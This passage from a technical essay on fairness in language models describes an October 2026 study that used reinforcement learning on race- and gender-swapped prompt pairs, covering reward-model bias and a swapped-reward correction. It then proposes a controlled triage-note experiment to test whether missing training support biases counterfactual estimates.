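Of these studies, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest to a bias audit. Its 2,582 pairs of prompts differ only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male). Language models wrote the pairs, checked them for naturalness and sorted them by whether the two versions should get the same answer. For example, cooking instructions should be the same for everyone, while a list of notable female filmmakers should differ from a list of male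 ones.

The researchers first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 10,000 prompts from conversations that mentioned no people. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward model's scores for several of its responses to each prompt. The main experiments used only pairs of prompts that should get the same answer, and every batch contained both versions.

Both versions were equally familiar at this stage, yet ordinary reinforcement learning widened the gap between them. On DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people with different demographic profiles, the model trained this way showed a larger difference than with any alternative the researchers tried. Language models acting as judges also found more stereotypes, changes of tone and unrequested comments about race or gender in its longer answers.

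The reward model accounts for part of this. It scored the same response about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. That shift is harmless here because the training compares only responses to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored responses higher when they were paired with the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. Training therefore encouraged the language model to tailor its answers to each group.

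The most successful alternative removes the incentive by comparing both sets of responses under the same prompt. Let x and x′ be the female and male prompts, y and y′ the responses to them, r the reward, and τ a rule that swaps gendered words. The method reduces

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

If the reward model adds a constant to the score of every response under the female prompt, that constant cancels in the first bracket. A constant added under the male prompt cancels in the second bracket in the same way.

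This method got the best scores from the judges and lost little general helpfulness. But all four alternatives only slowed the growth of the DiscrimEval gap. When Demir and colleagues added prompts that should get different answers, the gap ended as large as under ordinary training. The judges' scores are also noisy, since the three judges' agreement was only fair after correcting for chance.

Another alternative trained the model to predict the same next word under both prompts. This worked well for yes-or-no decisions but poorly for longer answers. When asked how to reach a savings goal, the resulting model suggested Black-led financial institutions and churches to a Black user but not to a white user, a difference that an audit of only single-word answers would have missed.

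The starting model had only a small gap between groups, even though its fine-tuning conversations mentioned no people. Prompts about people were unfamiliar at that stage, but that alone didn't produce a large gap. However, pretraining had surely included plenty of text about men, women and race. The starting model was also not very helpful, so its responses may have had less room to vary.

### Other explanations for poor transfer

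The successes and failures of augmentation don't show whether support matters, because both have several possible explanations. A model that trains on edits and then does badly on new text may have learned to ignore useful features that nobody edited, picked up the editors' habits, or trained on wrong labels. Each of these can lower accuracy even if every test text is well within the training support. Success is also hard to attribute to better support, because edited copies add variety and break misleading associations as well as making edits familiar to the model.

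The reinforcement learning result is clearer, because every method used the same pairs and differed only in how it rewarded the responses. It shows that familiarity with both versions of a text doesn't make a model treat them alike. But it can't show how much unfamiliarity with one version would have added to the difference in treatment, since no comparison model was trained on just one version of each pair.

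Augmentation can't correct an effect estimate for the original model either. Suppose again that changing "male" to "female" in a prostate record raises a triage model's rating by 30 points. The developer adds thousands of such records to the training data, each with the same urgency label as its original, and retrains the model. The edit then no longer changes the rating, because those labels trained the new model to ignore the word in these records. The original model's rating still rises by 30 points, and the new model's result can't be used to work out how much of that rise was due to unfamiliar text.

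### An experiment that would isolate support

To isolate the role of support, a researcher would have to change only which combinations the model has trained on. None of these augmentation studies does this, but it would be feasible by fine-tuning models in a setting where the true effect is known.

Clinicians could write several thousand triage notes, including some about an invented illness that pretraining can't have covered. The researcher assigns the urgency ratings by a rule that adds exactly 2 points if the patient is female, whatever the complaint. One training set includes men with the invented illness but no women with it. The other swaps 200 of the notes about women with chest pain for 200 about women with the invented illness, so the two sets have the same size and the same share of women. The researcher fine-tunes twenty copies of a model on each set, using different random seeds.

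The test uses new notes about men with the invented illness, edited to say "female". The correct effect is 2 points. The copies trained on notes about women with the illness should give estimates that cluster around 2. For the copies trained without such notes, the average estimate should differ from 2 if missing support biases it, and the estimates should vary from copy to copy if missing support makes the response arbitrary. Wrong labels, the amount of data and the quality of the test edits can't explain a difference between the two groups.

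Clinicians should also write natural female versions of the test notes. If the second group of copies gets these right but the automatic edits wrong, the remaining error comes from the editing and not from missing support. A third training set could replace the 200 natural notes with 200 automatic edits. If copies trained on it responded correctly to other automatic edits but not to the clinicians' versions, they would have learned the traces the editor leaves in the text. Repeating the experiment with 1, 10 and 50 notes about such women would show how rare a combination can be before the estimates go wrong.
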